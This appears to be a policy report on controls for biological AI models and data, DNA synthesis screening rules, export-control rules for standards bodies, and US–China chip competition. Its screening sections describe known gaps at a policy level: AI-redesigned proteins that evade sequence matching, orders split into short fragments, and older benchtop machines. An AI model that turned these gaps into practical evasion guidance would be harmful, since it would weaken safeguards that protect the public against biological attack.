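Officials who fear what a model could learn from biological data could try to control the data or the model instead of the instrument. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report on biological threats (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), treats biological data and biological AI tools as separate problems for governments and discusses both alongside the risks of general-purpose AI models and the screening of DNA orders.

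A reporting rule in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI is the closest the US government has come to singling out biological models. It required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but set a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The AI Diffusion Rule had only the 10²⁶ threshold, so it would have missed nearly every specialized biological model.

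Evo 2, a model that the nonprofit Arc Institute released in 2025, shows how much the choice of threshold matters. It has 40 billion weights and trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. A common estimate multiplies the two numbers by six:

6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (9.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about 22 times the biological reporting threshold but about 1/45 of the Diffusion Rule's threshold. Training computation is also a poor measure of how dangerous a biological model is. A small model trained on data from the right experiments could be more useful for altering a virus than a large one trained on data from every plant and animal.

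A control on models would also have to deal with publication. Academic groups develop many biological models and publish the weights, which puts those weights outside the EAR. If BIS tried to stop a university from publishing, it would face the same First Amendment questions as with general AI models, and the researchers would have a strong claim to be doing ordinary science.

Controls on data could be narrower, because most biological data are harmless. A rule could cover only data from experiments that link specific genetic changes in a virus to how easily it spreads or how well it evades immunity. Such experiments are expensive and relatively rare, so officials would have fewer datasets to watch. Evo 2's developers similarly chose to exclude viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from the model's training data.

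The objection to controlling sensitive biological data is that vaccine researchers need it too. A dataset showing which mutations let a virus escape antibodies can help someone design a worse virus, but it can also help a company update its vaccine before those mutations spread. Published data can't be withdrawn, and a determined user might further train an open model on the material its developers left out. Controls would be most effective for sensitive data that nobody has collected yet, if funders and scientists could agree in advance which experiments would produce it.

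A binding control on some biological data already exists, though its purpose is to stop foreign governments from exploiting Americans' personal information. Since April 2025, a Justice Department rule has barred Americans from many transactions that would give China and five other countries bulk genetic data about Americans. For genomes, the rule applies to data on more than 100 people. It doesn't cover the genomes of viruses.

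### How a company screens a DNA order

A laboratory that wants a gene usually orders it online from a synthesis company, which makes the DNA from the sequence the laboratory sends and mails it. If companies didn't screen orders, a customer could order parts of a dangerous virus without having a sample of it. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the concern to 2002, when scientists built poliovirus chemically. Private groups wrote the first screening software in the mid-2000s.

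A typical check has four steps:

1. The customer submits the sequence and some information about itself.
2. Software compares the sequence with a database of genes from pathogens and toxins.
3. If the software finds a worrying match, a biologist decides whether it is a real concern or a harmless similarity.
4. The company confirms who the customer is and why it needs the DNA. It then fills the order, refuses it or contacts the authorities.

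The software checks a long order in overlapping sections called windows. An order with L letters has L − w + 1 windows of length w, so a 1,000-letter order has 801 windows of 200 letters, or 951 windows of 50. A computer can easily check that many, but matches in shorter windows are harder to judge because they contain less evidence. Two 50-letter sequences will almost never match by chance, since there are about 10³⁰ possibilities, but dangerous organisms share many stretches of DNA with harmless relatives. A company that flags every shared stretch will spend much of its time reviewing legitimate orders.

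*CRC-Screen* (2026), a paper proposing a new screening method, describes two weaknesses in the usual approach. DNA pieces below a certain length can escape detection, and AI can redesign a protein so that it still works but its sequence is too different from the original to match.

Software can do better on both. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) tested four screening programs whose developers had recently updated them to catch AI-redesigned proteins, using short fragments of the genes for such proteins. Two reliably detected fragments as short as 50 letters, and upgraded versions of the other two improved. This is good evidence that a 50-letter requirement is technically feasible, at least for the best software. Horvitz still sees an urgent need for other methods, because the AI tools for redesigning proteins will keep improving.

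DNA suppliers also need to screen customers, not just sequences. A vaccine laboratory has good reason to order a gene from a dangerous virus, so the supplier must judge whether the customer really is one. ASPR's *Synthetic nucleic acid screening*, from the preparedness agency of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), advises suppliers to verify everyone who receives DNA containing a sequence of concern, not only the person who pays for it. Each party should also keep records of any transfer.

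### The industry protocol and the ISO standard

In 2009, several DNA synthesis companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common protocol for checking sequences and customers, keeping records and reporting suspicious orders. They acted because the government did not yet have guidance for such businesses, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. The consortium updated the protocol in 2017.

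The relevant international standard, ISO 20688-2 (2024), sets requirements for producing synthetic genes, controlling their quality and conducting biosecurity screening. Like most standards, it is voluntary. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) calls for governments to align their screening policies with ISO standards. Alignment would help companies that sell in several countries, which could otherwise face a different definition of a dangerous sequence in each market. Each government would still have to decide what happens after a match, such as whether a private start-up needs a permit to buy a toxin gene.

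### Where screening guidance uses BIS's control list

Federal screening guidance has drawn on export control lists since the beginning. In its *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* (2010), HHS told companies to look for genetic material from "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that US laboratories need federal permission to possess. Where applicable, companies were also told to look for genetic material from agents on the Commerce Control List. The two lists overlap, but the Commerce Control List matters mainly for foreign orders, because sending a listed gene abroad may require an export license.

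If a customer in Ohio orders a gene from a virus that is on BIS's list but isn't a select agent, the sale involves no export to another country. If the customer is in Toronto, the seller needs to find out whether ECCN 1C353 covers the gene. The seller can use one sequence search both to protect the public and to comply with export law.

BIS's list was a convenient starting point because it already had legal force and followed what the Australia Group had agreed. But the group designed it to control named organisms, so it leaves out harmful genes from unlisted ones. HHS tried to fix this in guidance published in the Federal Register (2023). It asked suppliers to keep illegitimate buyers from getting any genetic material that could contribute to disease or toxicity, even if the sequence didn't come from a listed pathogen. This covers more of the danger but is much harder to apply than looking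 up a virus by name, because scientists often don't know exactly what a gene does.

### From guidance to a condition of funding

HHS's guidance was voluntary, and companies that ignored it could undercut those that paid for screening. The Biden administration tried to change this by attaching a condition to federal research funding. The *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), would require institutions with federal funding to buy from suppliers that screened their orders. It followed from the same 2023 executive order that set the reporting thresholds for AI models.

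*A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* describes two planned stages of screening. From April 26, 2025, suppliers would check sequences of at least 200 nucleotides against the select agent list and the Commerce Control List. From October 13, 2026, they would check stretches of 50 nucleotides, look for harmful sequences from unlisted organisms and try to detect customers who ordered a dangerous sequence in pieces. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025), suppliers could choose their own screening software but were supposed to use NIST standards where these existed.

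On May 5, 2025, nine days after the first stage was due to begin, President Trump ordered the science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The replacement took 18 months. Trump also wanted to extend screening to research without federal funding, which makes up an estimated 25 percent of US work on human pathogens.

Meanwhile, a group of scientists, technologists, security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening in a letter dated June 3, 2026 (GEN, *Open Letter*, 2026). Major American synthesis companies also supported a law, which would benefit them commercially by making their competitors pay for screening too. Mehta and Hopkins say industry support helped the policy gain momentum, but they also warn of regulatory capture, in which companies shape a rule to suit themselves.

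### The November 2026 policy

The White House issued the new National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening on November 5, 2026. Recipients of federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from certified "Adherent Suppliers". According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王方, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the journal *Science*, the government will phase in the requirements over 340 days, so they would take full effect in October 2027.

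*New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by two biosecurity specialists at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, explains that a supplier must screen every order of at least 50 letters with NIST-verified software, confirm its customers' identities, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. A benchtop machine must not run a job unless a verified screener has authorized it, with limited exceptions for offline use.

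The largest change is that NIST will now test whether screeners and suppliers can catch orders designed to get past them. Under the 2024 framework, suppliers mostly vouched for their own screening. NIST will also write the screening standards and maintain the list of sequences of concern. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, HHS and the Department of Agriculture will maintain the public list of approved suppliers.

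If a DNA screening program fails NIST's test, suppliers can't use it to qualify to sell to federally funded customers. CAISI's tests of AI models have no comparable role in export licensing. A legal test is easier to write for DNA screening than for AI models, because NIST can send a screening program a set of dangerous and harmless sequences and count its mistakes. NIST still has to decide how many mistakes to accept and, as with CAISI's private tests, keep some test sequences secret.

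NIST may not have the money to do this well. It already had a program in this area, which *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*, a NIST publication, describes. Its new duties, however, depend on available funding. Drew Endy of Stanford, quoted by 王方, welcomes the move from voluntary screening to verification but doubts that NIST can count on funding for so much work in so little time.

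Other experts see gaps in the policy itself. Kevin Esvelt of MIT argues that someone could still order many pieces shorter than 50 letters from different suppliers and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that the rules for benchtop machines apply only to new ones. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or replace older machines but doesn't require them to. She also notes that someone could make a dangerous pathogen without synthesizing it from scratch.

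The policy still has some value despite these limits. Assembling a long sequence from very short pieces takes more skill and work, and each additional order gives a supplier another chance to become suspicious. A more basic problem is that a person planning an attack probably doesn't have a federal research grant, so the policy doesn't require anyone to screen that person's order.

### Which duties are binding

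Whether a company must screen an order depends on who is buying and where the DNA is going.

| Duty | Who has it | Legal force |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Get a license to export a listed pathogen, gene or machine when the EAR require one | Any exporter | Binding under ECRA, with civil and criminal penalties |
| Follow the 2023 HHS guidance | Suppliers, manufacturers and customers | Voluntary |
| Follow ISO 20688-2 | Synthesis companies | Voluntary unless a contract or regulation requires it |
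| Buy from Adherent Suppliers | Recipients of federal life sciences funding | A condition of funding, fully in force from October 2027 |
| Screen orders from those recipients with verified software | Suppliers that want their business | A condition of being an Adherent Supplier |
| Screen orders from privately funded American customers | Any supplier | No general federal duty |

NTI reports that an institution that violates the funding condition can immediately lose its funding and become ineligible for up to five years, and that one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The government can also use the False Claims Act, under which those who defraud it may owe three times its losses. Universities therefore have good reason to control how their laboratories buy DNA, although a future president could revise the policy without Congress.

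The export licensing requirement applies to every American supplier, including one that never sells to a university. If NIST's list of sequences leaves out a gene that ECCN 1C353 covers, the supplier still needs a license to send that gene abroad. NIST may also flag a sequence that BIS doesn't control, and export law might then let the supplier ship it to most countries without a license.

NTI wants Congress to combine two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, into a law that covers every supplier, reseller and benchtop manufacturer, whether its customers are American or foreign. Commerce would write binding rules within a year, and NIST would test the screeners, including against AI-designed sequences. Suppliers would then have to screen foreign orders even when no export license is required.

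An American law would still leave out most foreign sales. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify. Some of the others may screen without saying so. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own policies. Mehta and Hopkins think American purchasing rules could also lead foreign suppliers that want American customers to screen. That incentive is strongest for large companies that already sell to American universities. A small supplier with only local customers has little to gain from NIST's approval, and it may be in a country that doesn't require screening.

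## Sharing technology in standards bodies with restricted companies

A common international standard would make DNA screening more consistent, but American experts can help write one only by discussing technical details with people from other countries, including China. The EAR can treat such a discussion as an export. Few standards committees worried about this until BIS put Huawei on the Entity List. BIS has since written three rules to ease the problem, but the latest still excludes most of the technology that BIS tightly controls.

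### How a meeting can become an export

BIS added Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates to the Entity List on May 16, 2019, and added 46 more affiliates that August. Engineers needed a license to share even EAR99 technology with these companies, including in conversation, and BIS generally reviewed license applications under a presumption of denial.

Suppose an engineer from Qualcomm, an American designer of phone chips, wants a working group to adopt a new way of correcting errors in a radio signal. Other members doubt that it works, so the engineer explains unpublished test results. If a Huawei engineer is in the room, explaining those results may count as an unlicensed export by Qualcomm.

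Qualcomm's best defense would be that the information was public. IEEE (2019), the engineering society behind the Wi-Fi standards, relied on that argument in guidance to its members. It said that Huawei employees could not join closed technical discussions but could attend technical meetings open to all interested and qualified people, if the fees were reasonable and attendees could take notes.

The president of ANSI, the American member of ISO, argued more broadly that everything experts share while developing an ISO standard is public, because nobody has to keep it confidential (Hill, 2019, *Standards bodies ask for clarity on Huawei interactions*).

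BIS disagreed in its *General Advisory Opinion Concerning Prohibited Activities in the Standards Setting or Development* (August 2019). It said companies needed a license to share unpublished technology with Huawei in a closed working group, an email or a private presentation. They also needed one to circulate a position paper containing technology they did not intend to make public. This was a problem for ordinary committee work, because engineers often share more in drafts and discussions than appears in the final standard.

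### Silence in meetings and a reason to meet abroad

Dave and Prentice (2019), in *Some big tech firms cut employees' access to Huawei, muddying 5G rollout*, reported that Intel, Qualcomm, the research company InterDigital and the South Korean carrier LG Uplus had told their engineers to restrict informal conversations with Huawei's engineers. LG Uplus said it had no formal policy. Several people at smaller companies had received no such instructions.

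Informal conversations matter because rivals often settle disagreements in small groups, where engineers are more willing to explain proprietary ideas. 3GPP is the partnership that writes mobile network standards. At its June 2019 meeting in California, a chairman said the group would put more of these conversations on the public record. This gave companies some legal protection, but it also gave engineers a reason to share less.

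The companies were more cautious than the law required. BIS had temporarily allowed work with Huawei on 5G, and an export lawyer told Dave and Prentice that a ban on all contact was "excessive", since the rules restricted only transfers of technology. But it is hard to win a technical argument without explaining the technology. A company could be penalized for sharing too much, and the harm from staying silent would become clear only later, if a rival's design became the standard.

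More than two dozen American standards consortia, including the HDMI Forum and the Ethernet Alliance, asked the Commerce Department for an exemption in June 2019. They said some consortia had suspended Huawei's membership and others had limited the company to non-technical activities.

Excluding a company can hurt the remaining members. Members of a standards body usually promise to license on reasonable terms any patents the standard requires. A company outside the body makes no such promise, so it can charge more or sue. One commenter later warned BIS that excluded companies would have the opportunity and the incentive to "weaponize" their patents.

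The law also gave international bodies a reason to meet outside the United States. The EAR cover everything physically in the country, including technology that a foreigner brings to a meeting. If a German engineer presents an unpublished German design in California and a Huawei engineer takes it home, the presentation may need an American license. The same presentation in Munich would usually be outside the EAR. The Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged in 2024 that standards bodies had come to see the United States as "a less than ideal place" for their meetings.

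The RISC-V Foundation, which publishes an open standard for processor instructions, announced in late 2019 that it would move its legal home from the United States to Switzerland because members worried about political disruption. The move did little to free its American members from export controls, since US-origin technology is subject to the EAR wherever they share it.

### The rules for Huawei in 2019 and 2020

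BIS first dealt with the problem in May 2019 through a temporary license that allowed companies to work with Huawei as necessary to develop 5G standards in "a duly recognized international standards body". This created new uncertainty, because BIS had not said which bodies counted, and engineers who needed permission to discuss 5G presumably needed it for Wi-Fi too. In August BIS removed the 5G clause, saying that existing rules were sufficient, and posted the advisory opinion that many activities needed a license.

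Ten months later BIS withdrew the opinion and issued a more useful rule, *Release of "Technology" to Certain Entities on the Entity List* (2020). Companies could share some technology with Huawei and its 114 listed affiliates without a license, but only to develop or revise a standard in a "standards organization", which BIS defined using the government's criteria for voluntary consensus bodies. The rule covered EAR99 technology and technology that BIS controls only for anti-terrorism reasons. The latter is low-level technology that needs a license for only a few countries.

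BIS received 22 relevant comments, 18 of them from associations and industry groups. All generally supported the rule, but most said it hadn't removed the uncertainty. According to BIS's *Authorization of Certain "Items" to Entities on the Entity List* (2022), eight commenters pointed out that other listed companies had also joined standards bodies. A company could therefore share a design with Huawei but not with Hikvision, a listed maker of surveillance cameras.

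An engineer at a standards meeting might not know which companies are represented. In bodies made up of national delegations, participants declare a country but don't have to name their employer, and those who name it may not do so before the meeting starts. Eleven commenters also asked BIS to include software, because committees often exchange code to show how a proposed standard would work.

### The 2022 rule for the Entity List

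In September 2022 BIS extended the permission to other listed companies and added software and some cryptographic technology. It also stopped defining a standards organization. Instead, companies had to show that they were sharing the technology for a "standards-related activity" and that the participants intended to publish the resulting standard.

BIS argued in *Commerce Levels Playing Field to Support U.S. Stakeholder Participation* (2022) that the publication requirement "undermines any risk of unwanted transfer of proprietary technology." This overstates the protection, because a company may reveal details that never appear in the published standard. Limiting sharing to low-level technology and certain cryptography protected American secrets better.

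The Telecommunications Industry Association (TIA, 2023) said the rule had effectively met its concerns. Other commenters were less satisfied, mainly because the permission applied only to license requirements under section 744.11 of the EAR, which covers most of the Entity List. Since June 2020, BIS had added more than 400 entities whose license requirements cited a different section. Companies might also meet a Chinese military user or a Russian company that was restricted under other rules, so they still had to check who was taking part.

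BIS received nine relevant comments on the 2022 rule. They raised several specific problems:

- One organization expected its lawyers to keep it out of any meeting that a listed company might attend.
- Five commenters said that the rule seemed to cover work only until a standard was published, although companies do most of their compliance testing afterward.
- Five asked BIS to drop a condition that the standard be voluntary. Governments sometimes make standards compulsory later, as they do with international aviation standards.
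- One warned that listed companies shut out of a standards body might stop reporting security flaws they found in other members' products.

Nine comments can't show how many companies had withdrawn, and the commenters wanted looser rules. But anyone could confirm some of these problems by reading the 2022 rule.

### The 2024 rule

In July 2024, BIS removed qualifying releases of technology from the scope of the EAR. The two earlier rules had lifted only some license requirements. Under the new rule, a company that shares qualifying technology doesn't have to check whether another participant is on the Entity List, is a military user or comes from Russia. The EAR's recordkeeping requirements, which the earlier rules kept, no longer apply either.

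American and Russian aviation officials, for example, both work on safety standards at the International Civil Aviation Organization, and some of its other members are also subject to US export restrictions. BIS concluded that American aircraft makers would lose influence over those standards if export rules kept them from sharing technical information there.

The 2024 rule also carried out part of the national standards strategy that the Biden administration published in 2023. The strategy had four objectives: investment, participation, workforce, and integrity and inclusivity. BIS wrote the rule to serve the participation objective by removing barriers to private companies.

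| Measure | Who could receive the technology | What companies could share | Main condition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Temporary license, May 2019 | Huawei and its listed affiliates | What was necessary for 5G standards | A "duly recognized" body; clause removed in August 2019 |
| June 2020 rule | Huawei and 114 affiliates | Low-level technology | Work in a qualifying organization |
| September 2022 rule | Companies listed under section 744.11 | Low-level technology and software, and some cryptography | Intent to publish the standard |
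| July 2024 rule | Anyone | The same items | A published standard or intent to publish |

BIS rejected requests for the rule to cover everything that happens inside a recognized standards body, including general discussions of industry trends. But it accepted that standards work continues after a standard is published. The Linux Foundation's *The EAR and "Standards-Related Activities"*, a guide for groups that develop open standards, interprets the rule as covering reports of security flaws in products that use the standard, as well as "plugfests", private events where competitors check that their unreleased products work together.

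### The two-part test

BIS's *Patents and standards-related activity* sets out the current test in section 734.10(b) of the EAR. To meet the test, a company must release the technology or software for a standards-related activity, which includes writing, revising, interpreting and applying a standard. It must also meet one condition from each of two groups.

**What the company may release:**

- EAR99 items
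- items that BIS controls only for anti-terrorism reasons
- certain software and technology for cryptography
- certain software and technology for spacecraft, which BIS added in October 2024

**What the activity must be for:**

- a standard that is already published
- a standard that the participants intend to publish

BIS confirmed that a standard can count as "published" even if an organization sells it or provides it only to members, as long as any interested person can pay the fee and join. A specification that a private group keeps to itself would not qualify. The Linux Foundation suggests keeping clear records, such as meeting minutes, to show that participants intended to publish.

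Most technology that BIS controls for national security fails the first part of the test, even if everyone intends to publish the standard. BIS named cryptography and spacecraft as exceptions. According to Thompson Hine's *BIS, DDTC Publish a Series of Rules* (2024), the agency added the spacecraft items because it wanted Americans to help write the relevant international standards. BIS could also make exceptions for other technology.

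A company can also avoid the EAR by publishing its technology before the meeting. Standards bodies that post every document and open every session therefore depend less on section 734.10(b). But a company that publishes a valuable design gives it to all its competitors, including those that don't attend.

The test does not affect the State Department's arms rules, as the law firm Wiley notes in *Commerce Department Removes Key Export Control Barriers for U.S. Industry Participants* (2024).

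### An AI test, a memory chip and a flow cytometer

The two-part test gives different results for AI tests, chip design and biotechnology, and sometimes for two pieces of information in the same discussion.

| What an American engineer shares | Likely treatment under the Control List | Outside the EAR in standards work? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code and a scoring formula for an AI test | EAR99 | Yes |
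| A test's answer key that explains how to produce a listed pathogen | Controlled to prevent biological weapons | No |
| An unpublished design for a controlled AI chip | Controlled for more than anti-terrorism reasons | No |
| A laboratory's method for calibrating a flow cytometer | EAR99 or anti-terrorism only | Probably |
| A design for a controlled cytometer's detectors | ECCN 3E069 | No |

Suppose an American company proposes an ISO standard for measuring how often AI models obey malicious requests, and gives the committee its test code, some sample questions and its results. These are probably EAR99, and the committee intends to publish the standard, so the company doesn't need a license even if Huawei is there. This is true even if the sample questions don't appear in the standard.

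A standards committee might develop a test of whether an AI model can help make biological weapons. Its members could still agree on how to recruit testers and score answers, but an American company would need a license to give a Chinese member an answer key containing controlled instructions. A public standard for such a test would therefore probably describe the procedure and leave the most sensitive material to government testers such as CAISI.

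BIS removed ECCN 4E091 in November 2026, so unpublished model weights are presumably now EAR99. In theory, a company could therefore share its best model with a committee that includes Huawei, provided it really did so for standards work. No leading developer has an obvious commercial reason to do this.

Chip companies face a stricter limit. JEDEC, an American trade association, publishes the standards for high-bandwidth memory, which BIS has controlled since December 2024. The published text specifies how the memory must connect to a processor, and anyone may read it. But if a Chinese memory company is in the group, an American engineer may need a license to defend a proposal by explaining an unpublished way to design or make the memory. The separate rule on Americans who help Chinese factories make advanced chips could also apply, even if the technology is not subject to the EAR.

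According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule's license requirements for Singapore and four other countries cover advanced chips and related software and technology. An American chip designer may therefore now need a license to share some details with a Singaporean member of a working group, as well as with a Chinese one.

A new control can shrink the exemption even if BIS does not amend section 734.10(b), as happened in biotechnology. Before January 2025, the design of a 30-detector cytometer was probably either EAR99 or controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons, so an American maker could have explained it in a standards group. ECCN 3E069 ended that six months after BIS issued the 2024 standards rule. The maker can still explain how a laboratory should use or calibrate the machine, but not how to build it.

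The maker could share its production drawings with a Japanese colleague without a license, but sharing them with a Chinese colleague would require one, and officials would presume denial. Committees usually send documents to all their members, so the strictest rule for any member will often determine what the maker can submit. Applying for a license would rarely help, because officials would probably refuse one for China and a committee is unlikely to wait months for the decision.

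Most standards work may not need such sensitive information. Committees mainly agree on connections, measurements and test procedures, and one commenter told BIS that the unpublished technology they exchange is generally low-level. This is a good argument for Wi-Fi but a weaker one for new laboratory instruments and advanced memory, where engineers may have to explain how a product works to show that others could meet the proposed standard.

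### Chinese participation and US policy since 2025

Chinese delegations take part in the main international standards committees for AI and biotechnology. ANSI runs the secretariat of the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, which first met in Beijing in 2018. A German institute runs the secretariat of ISO's biotechnology committee. American companies can't keep Chinese experts out of these committees, so in practice they must share information with those experts or say less.

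BIS says that rival governments coordinate and subsidize their companies' standards work. Several commenters feared that US restrictions would encourage China to write its own standards, which American companies would have to follow to sell there. One said, for example, that if China adopted its own performance benchmark, Chinese companies and officials would decide how everyone tested their products.

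The Trump administration has kept the 2024 rule but has taken a more combative approach to standards bodies. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 accused Chinese companies of trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance, and told the State and Commerce Departments to use their positions in international bodies to oppose authoritarian influence.

The United States kept its most prominent position in the field in November 2026, when the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, re-elected its American secretary-general, Doreen Bogdan-Martin. Neenan (2026), in *Bogdan-Martin Re-Elected to Lead ITU*, calls her Washington's preferred candidate. She ran unopposed and won 164 of 173 votes, according to Telecompaper's *ITU member states return Bogdan-Martin for second term unopposed*. CRI's *La Cina rieletta nel Consiglio dell'Unione internazionale delle telecomunicazioni*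 (2026) reports that governments at the same conference re-elected China to the ITU's council. They also agreed to advance AI standards, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*.

These elections show that both countries have diplomatic support. They are weak evidence of whose engineers write the standards, because companies supply most of the technical proposals.

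BIS does not appear to have changed section 734.10(b) since it added the spacecraft items, or to have issued a final version of the 2024 rule. In 2019, IEEE let employees of Huawei's unlisted subsidiaries take part as individuals without restriction. But if the suspended Affiliates Rule returns in January 2027, it could make some meetings harder, because companies that want to share technology outside the exemption will also need to know who owns the other participants' employers.

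### Whether American participation recovered

Nobody has published good evidence that American companies returned to standards work after the 2024 rule. BIS asked for comments by September 2024 on whether the rule had removed barriers, but it does not appear to have published a response. In its earlier rules, BIS described the decline in participation using industry comments and gave no count of missed meetings or withheld proposals.

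Some of the worst fears from 2019 did not come true. 3GPP kept both Huawei and its American members, and in July 2020 it completed the 5G specifications it had planned for that March. The pandemic had forced it to cancel its in-person meetings, so export controls probably weren't the main cause of the delay.

Many standards bodies publish attendance lists and technical proposals. Researchers could use these to compare American companies' contributions before and after 2019, in groups with and without listed companies, and then look for a change after July 2024. They would need to count proposals as well as attendance, because in 2019 some companies kept sending engineers to meetings but told them to say less. The pandemic, the growth of online meetings and China's own investment in standards would complicate the comparison.

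## The dispute over restricting chips and models abroad

Nearly everyone in the American debate over AI exports wants the United States to stay ahead of China, but they disagree about how. Some think the United States should have far more chips than China, while others would rather have the whole world, including China, build on American products. Four years of controls on AI chips offer some evidence about who is right.

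### Four positions

People who want tight limits point to the computing power that leading models need. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* says training GPT-4 took about 25,000 graphics chips and cites expert estimates that the number could reach the millions by 2030. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said in September 2022 that the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies, including advanced chips. Republican Senator Jim Banks takes a similar view, as does Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* warns that exporting three million H200 chips in one year would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028.

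Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, opposes the controls. In May 2025 he called them "a failure" and said Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market had fallen from 95 percent to about 50 percent. He argues that a ban gives Huawei the revenue and software developers that Nvidia loses. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that summer that he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology, though not to the best of it. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, measured success in the AI race by how much of the world used American chips and models.

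The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank partly funded by technology companies, wants narrower controls. It would aim them at specific military risks, coordinate them with allies and leave most commercial sales unrestricted.

A fourth group would focus more on who uses the computing power. In 2023 Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that cloud companies verify their largest customers and report risky ones, as banks do. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also calls for such a scheme, arguing that Washington can't otherwise know how China is using American computing power. BIS moved in this direction with its November 2026 rule on rented chips.

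The positions overlap in practice. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* describes the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule as an attempt both to keep advanced chips from China and to tie other countries to American AI infrastructure and standards before China could offer an alternative. Anthropic supports tight limits on chips but objected when the government restricted Anthropic's own models without a published standard.

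### How much computing power China has

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centers in China. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated its capacity from satellite images. They work for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, and their method had several steps:

1. They measured the cooling equipment on each building, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat.
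2. From the cooling, they worked out that four buildings could supply 286 megawatts to their computers. Three were already running.
3. They used Epoch AI's own estimates of Huawei's chip sales to infer which chips filled the racks, allowing four months between sale and installation.
4. They converted the result, about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones, into H100 equivalents. A 910C does about three-quarters as many operations per second as an H100.

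The Horinger site in China has an estimated capacity of 81,000 H100 equivalents, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world. Even the top of the range is only about 12 percent. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

Comparing the largest data centers doesn't show each country's total computing power, since China could have many medium-sized ones and Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. There is no public count of those rentals. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* reports that researchers know fairly well how many chips China makes and buys, but that cloud companies don't publish how many they rent to Chinese customers. So an estimate that counts only chips inside China will understate the computing power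 Chinese developers can use.

Huawei plans to expand Horinger. Epoch AI expects another building to have room for 100,000 of the newer Ascend 950 chips and assumes about 76 percent of the racks will be full. Each chip is equivalent to roughly half an H100, so the building would add the equivalent of about 38,000 H100s. That is a large increase for Horinger but only about 3 percent of what Colossus 2 has now.

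### What Chinese developers say about the shortage

The most useful testimony comes from Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, who met investors in May 2026. A transcript of the meeting leaked in July. *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (李 and 温, 2026) reports that an institutional investor in DeepSeek confirmed the transcript was genuine. Liang said that every difference people see between Chinese and American AI, including in talent, comes down to computing resources. He thought DeepSeek would need 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950s to train a model as large as the biggest American ones, not counting chips for research.

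According to excerpts published by 凤凰网科技 in *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia Hopper chips and was 12 to 18 months behind the United States. *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI* (Li, 2026) reports that Liang estimated the Chinese industry's lag at 6 to 18 months.

Liang was asking for money, so he had a reason to blame a shortage that money might fix. But he said much the same in 2024, when DeepSeek wasn't raising funds. He told a Chinese interviewer then that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) describes other Chinese technology leaders lowering expectations in January for the same reason.

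In Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*, a Huawei executive gave a more optimistic account in 2025, claiming that Chinese chip firms had largely overcome the American limits and that China's models rivaled American ones. But Huawei sells the chips, so DeepSeek, which has to train on them, is the more reliable source.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Chinese models trail American ones by nearly every measure, but estimates of the gap vary. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index put it at 2.7 percent. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate of 6 percent, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3 percent, the lowest on record. Two months later,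 虎嗅网's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) reported that no Chinese model ranked in the top ten of the index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

| Measure | Date | American lead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stanford's AI Index | April 2026 | 2.7 percent |
| CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | June 2026 | 6 percent |
| China Daily's figure | October 2026 | About 3 percent |
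| Artificial Analysis | December 2026 | 18 points (65 to 47), or 28 percent |

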